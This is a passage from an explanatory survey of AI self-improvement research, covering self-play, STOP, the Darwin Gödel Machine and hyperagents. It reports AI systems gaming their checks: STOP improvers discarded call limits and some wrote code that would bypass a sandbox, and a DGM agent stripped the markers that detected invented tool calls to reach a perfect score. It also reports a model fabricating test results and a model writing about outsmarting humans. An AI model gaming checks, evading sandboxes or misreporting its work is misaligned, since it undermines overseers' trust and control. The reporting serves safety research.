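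The defences worked well against attacks the programs had already met, and they made some new attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 simulations per move, but only 4% at 4,096. But the defended programs did not learn the general idea behind the attacks. To a human player, the new attacks were minor variations on the old one and no harder to stop.

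### Strong on average, weak in places

A program's rating depends on the positions that usually arise in its games. Suppose it misjudges a type of position that decides one game in 10,000 against ordinary opponents. Correcting the error would raise its win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, too little for normal testing to detect. But an opponent who can produce such positions at will could win nearly every game.

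Self-play can hide such an error because both sides share it. A player that can't see that a ring is in danger has little reason to attack one, so the training games contain few examples of rings being captured. In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but Wang and colleagues found that even superhuman programs were still far from such a strategy. Their attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but loses to amateurs.

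KataGo trained mainly to beat copies of itself, but its developers wanted a program that could beat anyone. Success in self-play was therefore a proxy objective, even though each game was scored correctly and Go had seemed one of the safest domains for self-improvement.

### Language models that set their own tasks

A language model learning to reason has no opponent to supply new challenges, and people usually write the problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) made one model both the proposer, which invents programming tasks, and the solver, which attempts them. Software that runs Python code checks the tasks and the answers.

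Each task involves a program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. For a program that doubles a number and adds one, the solver might get the program and the input 3 and have to predict the output, 7. It might instead get the program and the output and have to find an input, or get several pairs of inputs and outputs and have to write the program. The checker runs every proposed program twice and rejects any that crashes or gives different outputs.

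The solver earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's average success rate, *s̄*, over several attempts:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{s} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{s} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{s} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proposer receives a reward of 0.75 for a task that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts, and no reward for a task that is impossible or that the solver always gets right. This favors tasks that the solver can only just manage.

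The best-known run started from a coding model with seven billion weights. Its average score on standard tests of coding and mathematics rose from 40.2% to 50.4%, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. Surprisingly, its mathematics score rose from 23.9% to 39.1% even though it had trained only on code. Coding models that other teams trained on human-written tasks gained an average of just 0.65 points in mathematics.

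"Absolute zero" refers to the supply of tasks, not the model's starting ability. The first task used a program that just returned its input, but the model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code. Larger models gained more, improving by 5.7 points with three billion weights, 10.2 with seven billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. The smallest stopped improving on the practised tasks after about 200 training steps.

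The learning algorithm and reward formulas stayed fixed here too. Training the proposer was a small step towards meta-level improvement, because a better proposer gives the solver better material. In a test with a general-purpose model, this training accounted for only 1.4 points of a seven-point gain.

Zhao and colleagues were alarmed when a version that started from Meta's Llama 3.1 model wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They named this the "uh-oh moment", reported several worrying passages from the same model and called for human oversight of such systems. The sentence is weak evidence of a new goal, because models can write such things without acting on them, and this was the least capable model they trained. But neither reward depended on what the reasoning said, so training did not penalise such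 statements. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) notes that self-training can also weaken a model's safety behaviour.

### Why language-model self-play stalls

Even a perfect answer checker doesn't ensure that self-play produces useful problems. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for much longer than earlier teams on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proposer, which wrote problems for the solver, learned to hack its reward by making them needlessly complicated. Eventually more than 80% of the problems required the solver to prove that at least one of several statements was true. They were hard enough to earn the proposer a reward but did little to help the solver with the problems the researchers cared about.

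Their remedy was a "Guide", another copy of the model, which scored each new problem for clarity and relevance. On a set of about 3,300 problems, a model with seven billion weights trained with the Guide solved more than a related model with 671 billion weights. The comparison favours the small model because it had 200 rounds of training on those problems, while the large one had four attempts at each. The Guide depended on people, who read its early output, identified bad problems and revised its instructions, much as Lenat had done for EURISKO.

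In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) removed mechanical checks from a system like Absolute Zero to see which mattered. In some runs, the solver answered each question 16 times and earned a reward for agreeing with itself, whether or not the answer was right. Surprisingly, accuracy rose from 14% to 67% while Python still rejected faulty tasks. Without that check, accuracy fell below 1%. Within about 200 steps, the solver was giving the same wrong answer nearly every time and earning almost the maximum reward.

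Rewarding only correct answers didn't prevent the collapse in Python. The proposer filled the training set with programs whose output could change between runs, so there was often no stable answer to learn. In a simpler language where every program had one definite output, solvers that received true answers neither collapsed nor improved.

Partial failures were easy to miss. When the filter let through 40% of the faulty programs, accuracy on the practised task fell to 0.4%, but an average over a wider set of tests stayed slightly above its starting level. A strict filter prevented collapse, but learning was fast for only about 160 steps, then slowed and stopped at around 440. By the end, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks were suitable for training.

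*R-Diverse* (2026) describes models that reword their problems but keep testing the same few skills, so the tasks look more varied than they are. *Tool-R0* (2026) applied self-play to the use of software tools. Smaller models often stopped improving within a few rounds, while larger ones improved more slowly but for longer.

When no program can check the work, as with essays or research plans, another model usually has to judge it. Chen and colleagues point out that the judge's competence then limits the reward. If the judge can't tell a good answer from a merely persuasive one, training can't teach the solver the difference. Researchers are trying to train better judges and to find rewards that need no checker. But *CompassPlay* (September 2026), a self-play method that redesigns the proposer's reward, still relies on Python or Lean to decide whether an answer is right.

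## The Self-Taught Optimizer: why the starting model's ability matters

Self-play changes a model's weights, but *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) froze them and let the model rewrite part of its scaffold. The experiment started with a short program that uses a language model to improve other programs, and applied that program to its own code. STOP could draw on what GPT-4 had learned about programming, whereas EURISKO had little knowledge to guide it when it edited its own rules forty years earlier. Repeating the experiment with weaker models therefore tested Yudkowsky's claim that self-improvement yields little without prior intelligence.

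### One round of self-improvement

An "improver" is a program that takes a piece of code and tries to return a better version. A "utility" is a function that scores the code. Zelikman and colleagues wrote the first improver, the seed improver, by hand. It shows the model the code and a description of the utility, asks for several improved versions, scores them and returns the best.

The improver needs a score too. Its "meta-utility" is the average utility of the programs it produces over a set of downstream tasks:

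$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)$$

Here *I* is the improver, *L* is the language model, and *D* is the set of tasks, each with its own utility *u* and starting program *s*. If an improver's programs score 60%, 70% and 80% on three tasks, its meta-utility is 70%.

Because the improver is itself a piece of code, it can work on its own source. One round goes like this:

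1. The current improver receives its own code as the program to improve, with the meta-utility as the score.
2. It asks the model for several rewritten versions of that code.
3. Each version gets a trial. Using the same frozen model, it tries to improve the starting program for every downstream task, and the results give its meta-utility.
4. The current improver returns the version it found best, which takes over for the next round.

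Only the improver changes, while the model, the utilities and the outer loop that runs the rounds stay fixed. The meta-utility is a proxy objective because it measures how well an improver rewrites task programs rather than how well it rewrites improvers.

### Opposite results from stronger and weaker models

The main test used a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A hidden rule selects some of the ten positions in a string of 0s and 1s, then labels the string by whether those positions contain an odd or even number of 1s. A few of the labels are wrong. The task program gets 100 labelled strings and must label 20 new ones. Random guessing would score about 50%.

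With GPT-4, the average score on unseen puzzles rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. This average covers only five runs, and individual runs sometimes got worse from one round to the next. Each round took about 3,000 calls to GPT-4, which made repeating the experiment expensive.

The average fell with GPT-3.5 and with Mixtral, an openly available model. Only three of 25 GPT-3.5 runs (12%) gained 3% or more. Yet GPT-3.5's seed improver had scored 65% against 61% for GPT-4's, so the starting scores did not predict which model would improve more. Zelikman and colleagues attribute GPT-4's lower starting score mainly to its more ambitious programs, which often ran out of time. One tried to train a neural network for a thousand passes through the data.

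GPT-3.5 often proposed sensible ideas but implemented them badly. Some of its improvers made random replacements in the code they were meant to improve. If such an improver had a 1% chance of damaging each line, a ten-line task program would have a 90% chance of escaping damage, but a 60-line improver would have only a 55% chance. Random replacement could therefore look harmless on the tasks and still break the improver when applied to its own code.

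Other GPT-3.5 runs stalled. When most of the proposed changes made things worse, an improver that accidentally returned its input unchanged could win the comparison. It then returned its own code unchanged, so no later round could make progress. Mixtral declined more slowly, partly because many of its changes were trivial, such as better documentation.

GPT-4 produced many unworkable ideas, including "genetic algorithms" that changed random characters, but enough of its proposals worked for selection to find some. The most common proposal was to keep several of the best versions and develop each further. This resembles Tree of Thoughts, a scaffold published after GPT-4's training data ended in 2021. Later rounds tended to produce smaller refinements, though one run introduced a new search strategy at its seventh step.

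Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers, after four rounds, and tried it on five new tasks without changing it:

| Task | Seed improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT (find true/false values that satisfy a list of conditions) | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Parity without noise | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| Maxcut (divide a network to cut as many connections as possible) | 58.7% | 74.2% |
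| String grid distance (a programming-contest problem) | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Quadratic assignment (match facilities to locations) | 20.6% | 22.1% |

These gains are evidence that the improver's strategy was not specific to the parity puzzle, which had never appeared in its prompts for rewriting itself. But this was a single improver, and part of its advantage may have come from requesting more candidates, a batch at each of three levels of randomness. On the parity puzzle, a simple hand-written search that used every permitted call scored 64.2%, about three points more than GPT-4's seed improver.

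### Impossible scores and discarded limits

One early version of the parity test reported an "accuracy" of more than 1000%, a clear case of reward hacking. The scoring code counted matches between predictions and correct answers, then divided by the number of answers, without checking the shape of the list of predictions. If a program returned its 20 predictions as a column when the scorer expected a row, the software could compare every prediction with every answer. Random guesses would then match in about 200 of the 400 comparisons, and 200 divided by 20 is 1000%.

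The improvers also dropped limits on how many times they could call the model and the scoring function. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce these limits, most generated programs obeyed them at first, but the programs that ignored them scored better, so the improver selected those. Some later versions left out the instructions about limits, supposedly to simplify the code. This was a basic form of goal drift. Zelikman and colleagues responded by moving the limits into the description of the utility, which the improver was not rewriting.

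In a separate check of 10,000 proposed improvements per model, 0.42% of GPT-4's and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's contained code that would have bypassed a restricted environment. An explicit warning did not reduce these rates.

Selection can also reduce misbehaviour. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes an eight-day run of AIDE², a much stronger system, in which hidden evaluations determined which changes were kept. The run produced seven successive improvements that carried over to four unseen benchmarks. On a separate set of tasks, the reward hacking rate fell from 55% to 32%, although nothing in the loop explicitly rewarded honesty. The final rate was seven points below a human-engineered agent's. Hiding the evaluations may have helped, but the result does not show whether it did.

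### Is there a minimum ability?

STOP tested only three models, too few to establish the apparent threshold between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 achieved a gain of 3% or more in 12% of runs, so ten fresh runs would have about a 72% chance of including at least one such gain. A developer who could run all ten and reliably pick the best would usually see improvement, even though performance falls on average with GPT-3.5. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that a better scaffold and a larger budget might compensate for a weaker model.

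Later models can still fail in the same way. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, let an agent write its own tools while it worked on real software problems. After every step, a prompt asked it whether a new tool would help. They compared it with the same basic agent without tool-writing on 50 problems:

| Model | Basic agent | Agent that writes its own tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 44% | 14% |
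| GPT-5-Mini | 60% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 68% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62% | 76% |

GPT-5-Nano fell from 22 solved problems to seven. It misunderstood the purpose of the tools and often got stuck in a loop. GPT-5-Mini solved one fewer problem, but on the full set of 500 it rose from 59.8% to 63.0%. GPT-5-Nano came out more than two years after GPT-4 and could already solve nearly half the problems, so skill at a task doesn't guarantee that a model can improve its own scaffold. However, the agent discarded its tools after each problem, so the experiment tested whether a model could make a useful change, not whether its gains would build on one another.

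A model might fail to improve itself because it writes poor updates or because it makes poor use of good ones. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these abilities by having one model write updates to prompts, memories and reusable instructions for another. Surprisingly, which model wrote the updates hardly mattered. The best and worst of seven writers differed by at most 3.1 percentage points on any of three benchmarks, and updates from a model with nine billion weights helped about as much as those from Claude Opus 4.6.

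The model using the updates mattered more. Qwen3-32B, the weakest user, loaded the stored instructions in only 25% of its attempts, against 96% for Claude Opus 4.6. After loading them, it followed them 14% of the time, against 76% for Claude Opus 4.6. On software problems, Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 points, while a larger Qwen model gained 19.3. Claude Opus 4.6 gained only 2.6, probably because it already solved 74% of the problems.

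The pattern was less clear on another benchmark, where the weakest model gained as much as Opus. Qwen3-32B also more than doubled its score on software problems, from 3.6% to 8%. And writing instructions for an agent may be easier than writing working code that can then rewrite itself, as STOP required.

Checking changes before keeping them can lower the ability a model needs to improve itself. STOP replaced its improver every round, even if the replacement was worse, so one bad round could damage the next. The system in *Self-Harness* (2026) looks for patterns in its failures, proposes small changes and keeps a change only after checking that it hasn't broken anything that used to work. Three models, including one with 35 billion weights, improved their own scaffolds this way on all three benchmarks, and the gains extended to tasks outside the set used for improvement. *Mendel Gödel Machine*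 (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that evolving a population of agents raised another model of that size from 50.8% to 93.3% on a coding benchmark. With a rule like Self-Harness's, GPT-3.5 would probably have stalled more often and declined less.

Without an outside score, a model has to recognise good changes as well as make them. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) proposes a "capability threshold" for this kind of self-improvement. A model with one billion weights frequently turned correct answers into wrong ones when it revised its work, while models with 12 billion or more made better use of their own feedback. A model with four billion improved at logic puzzles involving two or three people, but its feedback was too poor for it to progress to puzzles with six to eight. The paper also cites gains that other teams found in models with as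 few as 1.5 billion weights, so the size required seems to depend on the task and the model family.

The clearest case for a threshold comes from a system that edits its weights and not its scaffold. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, ran the same procedure on four sizes of one model family. Each agent carried out household tasks in a text simulation, then examined its record and tried to edit its own weights without training:

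- The model with two billion weights did the tasks too badly for the procedure to measure any change.
- The four-billion model tested some edits, found none that helped and left itself unchanged.
- The nine-billion model edited itself without properly requesting a test. It then waited for results that could not arrive, and its edit failed the final check.
- The 27-billion model found that many of its replies ran out of space before they reached an action. It made an edit that reduced this problem and raised its completion rate on unseen tasks from 41.6% to 45.2%.

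Each of the smaller models failed at a different stage. A model needs to do its tasks well enough to produce a useful score, find a change that helps, and test that change correctly. "Minimum ability" therefore covers several abilities, and a model can have some of them without the others. The evidence is limited, since even the largest model kept only one edit in four sessions, and another model family might behave differently.

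The task can matter as much as the model. Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, had one frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rewrite its scaffold for several text-based games. In one version of the experiment, it could also rewrite the strategy it used to find changes. The figures are average progress through each game:

| Game | Original scaffold | Rewrites scaffold | Also rewrites strategy |
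|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 42.0% | 77.3% | 81.3% |
| Crafter | 11.6% | 36.4% | 44.6% |
| TextWorld | 40.0% | 46.0% | 65.0% |
| MiniHack | 0.8% | 5.8% | 15.8% |
| NLE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The same model seems to be above the threshold on BabyAI and below it on NLE, a much harder dungeon game. Zhou suggests that the model may have failed on NLE because it lacked the ability to play or because scores near zero gave it nothing to learn from. If every version scores zero, even a capable improver can't tell which is best. The MiniHack results show that a model can improve from a very low starting score if some versions do better than others.

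Rewriting the strategy appears to help in these games, but it made little difference on held-out puzzles from another game. The model could also reason longer when it rewrote the scaffold than when it played, because Zhou turned off extended reasoning during play. Some of the gains may therefore come from storing the results of that longer reasoning in the scaffold.

### Gains that extra computing could explain

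A scaffold can score higher after self-improvement without being better in general, because it calls the model more often or fits peculiarities of the tasks used to select it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compared automatic scaffold improvement with using more computing on each task, giving both approaches the same amount of feedback and computing. As *Dalek* (2026) summarises the results, scaffold improvement did not consistently do better, and its gains carried over only weakly to unseen tasks. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) found that extra model calls and fitting to the selection tasks explained a large share of the gains in many settings.

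A strong model may therefore look better than a weak one at improving its scaffold when it is actually better at using extra attempts. To separate these abilities, an experiment would have to give each model the same extra computing with its original scaffold, then test the improved scaffold on new tasks.

Freezing the model probably limits what any scaffold can eventually achieve, but it doesn't make progress toward that limit predictable. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues this with a mathematical model. If rewrites only rearrange tools and methods the scaffold could already use, progress should level off smoothly. But a rewrite that adds a new kind of tool can make many other programs possible, so performance may jump after a long flat period. The paper advises developers to track whether rewrites are still expanding what the scaffold can build, even when the weights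 never change.

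## The Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents: agents that rewrite their own code

The Self-Taught Optimizer rewrote one short program, but in 2025 two research teams let complete coding agents rewrite themselves. These agents can open files, run commands and fix bugs in large software projects, and their own code is a software project they can edit in the same way. Both teams kept an archive of earlier versions but used different rules to choose which version would make the next change.

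### Always building on the best version

In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), the best version of the agent so far always wrote the next one. It reviewed the results of earlier versions, chose an improvement and added it to its own code. Half of each version's score came from benchmark results and half from speed and low cost. The foundation models, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed frozen.

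Over 15 rounds, the agent's success rate on 50 real software problems rose unevenly from 17% to a peak of 53%. It reached 38% in round 4, fell to 27% by round 8 and jumped to 47% in round 9, when the agent wrote itself a tool for finding where a program defines a name. It was back at 27% in round 13 and peaked in round 14. Some of this movement must be chance, since the test had only 50 problems, but nobody could have predicted the next six rounds from the first eight. The run cost about $7,000.

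The same method barely helped with hard mathematics and science questions. The agent could pass these to o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length. By itself, o3-mini scored 87% and 79% on the two tests, but the agent as a whole averaged only 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the reasoning routines the agent added interrupted o3-mini's own reasoning, which may have lowered its scores.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

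A system that always builds on its best version can get stuck if that version is a dead end. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets almost any version in its archive become a parent. Its name combines Darwinian evolution with Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but the DGM tests its changes instead of proving that they help.

It started with a simple agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each iteration went like this:

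1. A selection rule picked a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the record of a task that the parent had failed and proposed one general improvement.
3. The parent received this proposal as an ordinary programming task and carried it out on its own code, which produced a child.
4. The child attempted ten benchmark tasks. If it could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise the system discarded it.
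5. Children that passed attempted 50 more tasks. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest then attempted another 140.

Only the agents' scaffold changed, while the foundation models, the selection rule, the instructions for o1 and the benchmarks stayed fixed. o1 diagnosed the parent agent's failures, rather than the parent itself, because it was better at reasoning than the other models then available.

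The selection rule gave each agent a weight,

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

where α is the share of tasks it solved and *n* is the number of its children that could edit code. An agent's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to its weight. An agent that solved 50% of its tasks and had no children had a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solved 20%. Once the better agent had nine working children, its weight fell to 0.05, and the two were about equally likely to be parents.

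### What 80 iterations achieved

The DGM ran for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench (real problems reported in Python projects) and Polyglot (exercises in six programming languages). On SWE-bench, the score rose from 20.0% for the starting agent to 50.0% for the best one. On the full Polyglot benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best Polyglot agent had scored 38.0% on the smaller set of tasks that guided selection, so that score overstated its ability. The 50.0% on SWE-bench also comes from tasks that guided selection.

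The improvements were sensible engineering changes. The agents learned to view selected lines of a file, replace one piece of text without rewriting the rest, produce several solutions and have a model choose the best, and take earlier attempts into account.

Zhang and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (smaller set) |
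|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine where the starting agent made every edit, the improver never changed, so the process wasn't recursive. That version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. The 11-point difference is evidence that improved agents made better edits. So is the share of child agents that could still edit code, which was 51% in the full system and 33% with the fixed improver.

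The comparison isn't quite fair, though. The full SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the run with the fixed improver cost about $10,000, so some of the extra 11 points may come from more computing. Zhang and colleagues reported repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% on the smaller set.

The improvements carried over to other models, but very unevenly. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks, against 19.0% for the starting agent. With o3-mini, it solved 33.0%, against 23.0%. The best Polyglot agent's gain depended heavily on o3-mini, the model used during its evolution. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it scored 33.3%, against 32.0% for the starting agent, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 36.8%, against 35.6%.

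Transfer between benchmarks was just as lopsided. The SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's 14.2%, without having practised on it. The Polyglot agent beat the starting agent by only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. The size of an agent's gain on one benchmark poorly predicted how well that gain would transfer.

### Worse versions that led to better ones

Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded both and never reached the best agent by that route. In *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI, which developed the system with the University of British Columbia, describes some of these weaker ancestors as instrumental in later breakthroughs.

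Agent 24, which could replace an exact piece of text in a file, became the ancestor of many later agents. Other agents tried different ways to make editing more precise, and their results varied widely. Even someone who knew that better editing would help could not have predicted which attempt would succeed.

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) measured how well an agent's present score predicts the success of its descendants. They compared the scores that guide selection in the two earlier systems with the best result any descendant achieved. On SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.44 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent and 0.29 for the DGM. On Polyglot, it was 0.27 and 0.38, respectively. Even the highest of these correlations means that an agent's score accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in its descendants' success.

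A benchmark measures how well an agent solves tasks, but the quality of its descendants also depends on how well it can improve itself and how easy its code is to extend. Suppose one agent adds a shortcut that solves a few more tasks but makes its code hard to change, while another reorganises its tools, which gains nothing at first but makes the next five improvements easy. The agent with the shortcut would score higher on the benchmark.

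Wang and colleagues' remedy was to judge an agent by its whole family, meaning the agent and all its descendants so far:

$$\text{family score} = \frac{\text{tasks solved by the family}}{\text{tasks attempted by the family}}$$

Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 24 each. Together they solve 78 of 180, or 43%. Agent B solves 24, but its two children solve 33 each, for a total of 90 of 180, or 50%. The DGM would favour A as the next parent, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B.

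Family scores predicted the best descendants much better, with correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot when agents with more test results are given more weight. Without the weighting, the SWE-bench correlation drops to 0.51, not far above the 0.44 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent.

All three systems then started from the same agent, which solved 40% of a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, the DGM 53.3% and the Self-Improving Coding Agent 50.0%. The top two scores are only two tasks apart, so the difference in processor time is more convincing. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the DGM used 1,231. The Self-Improving Coding Agent got stuck partway through, repeatedly producing prompts that were too long for its model.

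In a longer run on all 500 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine improved an agent from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 unseen tasks from a related benchmark, the gain was smaller, from 34.8% to 40.1%, but the final score was still half a point above that of the leading human-designed agent using the same model.

Family scores make the search more efficient, but nobody can use them to predict what a new agent will lead to. An agent has no family score until it has descendants, so its makers have to build and test several more versions to find out whether it leads to better agents.

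### A perfect score from removing the evidence

When its context became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up tool calls, writing text that looked like a command and its output without running anything. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when none had run. Sakana AI explains that the false record became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its changes as tested.

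Zhang and colleagues set the DGM to work on this problem. They added markers to the record of every real tool call. If a marker appeared in text the model had written, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for inventing no tool use and, once it had done that, up to one more for using tools every time it called the model. The final score was the average across the tasks, with a maximum of 2.0. The researchers instructed the agents not to change the markers and hid the functions that checked for them.

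The run lasted 150 iterations. Agent 96 came second with a score of 1.67, which it earned legitimately. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use to detect invented calls, and had then tried several remedies. One was to delete an invented call from the model's output. The model can still invent calls after this change, but the deleted calls can't mislead the agent later.

Agent 114 got the perfect score after only two changes to the starting agent. The decisive change made the agent record its tool calls in a tidier format without the markers, so the checking functions had nothing to detect and the model could go on inventing tool use without losing points. The researchers discovered this by reading the change. If they had relied on the scores, they would have picked agent 114 over agent 96.

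This was reward hacking, even if the edit was an innocent attempt to tidy the code. It did break an explicit instruction, though.

Zhang and colleagues also found that such gaming was more frequent when they left the checking functions visible, although they gave no rates. Hiding the functions was not enough because the evidence still passed through code that the agents could edit. EURISKO had a similar weakness, which let its rule H59 add its own name to the records of other rules' discoveries. A safer design would record tool calls outside the agent, where its edits could not affect them.

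The system could also have cheated in the main SWE-bench run. The model that proposed improvements could see the private tests for each failed task, so it could have suggested building the answers into the agent. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of this. There were also gains with other models and on other benchmarks, so memorised answers probably don't explain much of the improvement.

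### Making the improver editable

The DGM relies on its assigned task and its self-improvement both being programming. An agent that got better at judging research papers would not necessarily get better at rewriting itself. The instructions for diagnosing failures were also specific to coding, and the system could not change them.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the assigned work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself, so the improver is no longer fixed. The meta agent can change prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the number of calls to the foundation model. The foundation model, the tasks, the scoring and the number of iterations stayed fixed. In the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents did too.

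The first meta agent received almost no guidance. Its prompt told it to modify any part of the code, and it could see the results of earlier versions and the number of iterations left. The researchers ran the system five times, for 100 iterations each, on two jobs at once. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot's movements while it learns. These are the median scores on unseen tasks, where 1 is perfect accuracy for paper review:

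| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM customised by hand for these jobs | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The agent started at zero in paper review because it gave its answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't read, so that score doesn't measure the model's ability to judge papers. One later version accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, so an agent can get about half the answers right without any judgement. Measured against that baseline, the improvement was about 20 percentage points, not 71. The hyperagents' lead over the customised DGM was not statistically significant for either job, but they achieved their scores without customisation.

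During the run, the agents wrote rewards for training a robot to walk forward. In the final test, they had to write a reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that taught it to jump. The obvious choice is to reward height directly, but a robot trained that way stands as tall as it can and stays there.

The hyperagents also developed tools for improving themselves that nobody had asked for. One program recorded every version's scores and calculated whether recent versions were better than earlier ones. Another stored conclusions for later versions to read. In one run, the hyperagent recorded that version 55 judged papers with 63% accuracy but was too harsh, and that version 64 was more balanced at 61%. Version 66 accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. The hyperagent attributed this to an overcorrection and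 recommended combining version 55's critical reasoning with version 64's balance.

### Whether the ability to improve carries over

If the meta agents had become generally better at improving task agents, they should also do well on an unfamiliar task. Zhang and colleagues tested this on grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs, froze its meta agent and gave it 50 iterations to produce a better task agent. They then measured the gain in test score from the initial task agent to the best new one.

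The median gain was 0.630 with the experienced hyperagents, and 0.0 with the original starting hyperagent. Agents from the customised DGM also gained 0.0, so their success with papers and robots had not made them better improvers elsewhere. To find out which part of a hyperagent mattered, the researchers transferred the parts separately:

| Part transferred | Median gain | Gains in the five runs |
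|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 |

The meta agent accounts for nearly all of the benefit, and it helped in every run. Its new skill carried over to a task it had never attempted, which is some of the most direct evidence that a system has improved its own ability to improve.

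It is less clear how sophisticated that skill was. The task agents also started at zero in mathematics because of formatting failures. An experienced meta agent had already dealt with this problem in paper review, so it may have partly transferred a habit of checking that the scoring program can read the answers. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this habit from that of better grading methods.

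A longer test showed a much smaller advantage. The researchers let experienced and inexperienced hyperagents work on mathematics grading for 200 iterations, this time with meta agents that could keep changing. The experienced ones reached a median score of 0.640 and the others 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Previous experience gave a head start, but there is little evidence that it led to a higher final score. If gains had been compounding strongly, the gap should have widened during the run.

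### Why the gains level off

In these experiments, hyperagents stopped improving within a few hundred iterations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and scores may be the cause. They also let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which was initially random choice. In every run, the hyperagents reinvented a well-known strategy that favours promising agents but gives a bonus to those rarely tried. The average test score was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the hyperagents' rules and 0.532 with the researchers' own rule, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

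Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, most of them at the University of Cambridge, blame fixed tests. Once the leading candidates get similar scores, the system can't tell which to build on. Their Red Queen Gödel Machine of 2026 therefore lets the evaluator improve too. It keeps one evaluator for a stretch of the search, then compares it with challengers on a fixed set of examples with known answers. A challenger replaces the current evaluator only if it is reliably better, and the system then erases the old evaluator's scores.

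They used it to develop agents that write research papers. A panel of four automated reviewers accepted 40.5% of the best agent's papers, compared with 21.8% for an agent developed with a fixed evaluator. But automated reviewers are a questionable measure of quality. In the same project, they accepted AI-written papers at up to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones, until the researchers rewarded them for telling the two apart.

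On mathematical proofs, the best agent averaged 4.33 out of 7, against 4.07 for a hand-built system, but produced fewer fully correct proofs. The fixed examples keep the evaluator from drifting, but Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator can only be shown to be better in ways that those examples can measure.

### The safety case and its limits

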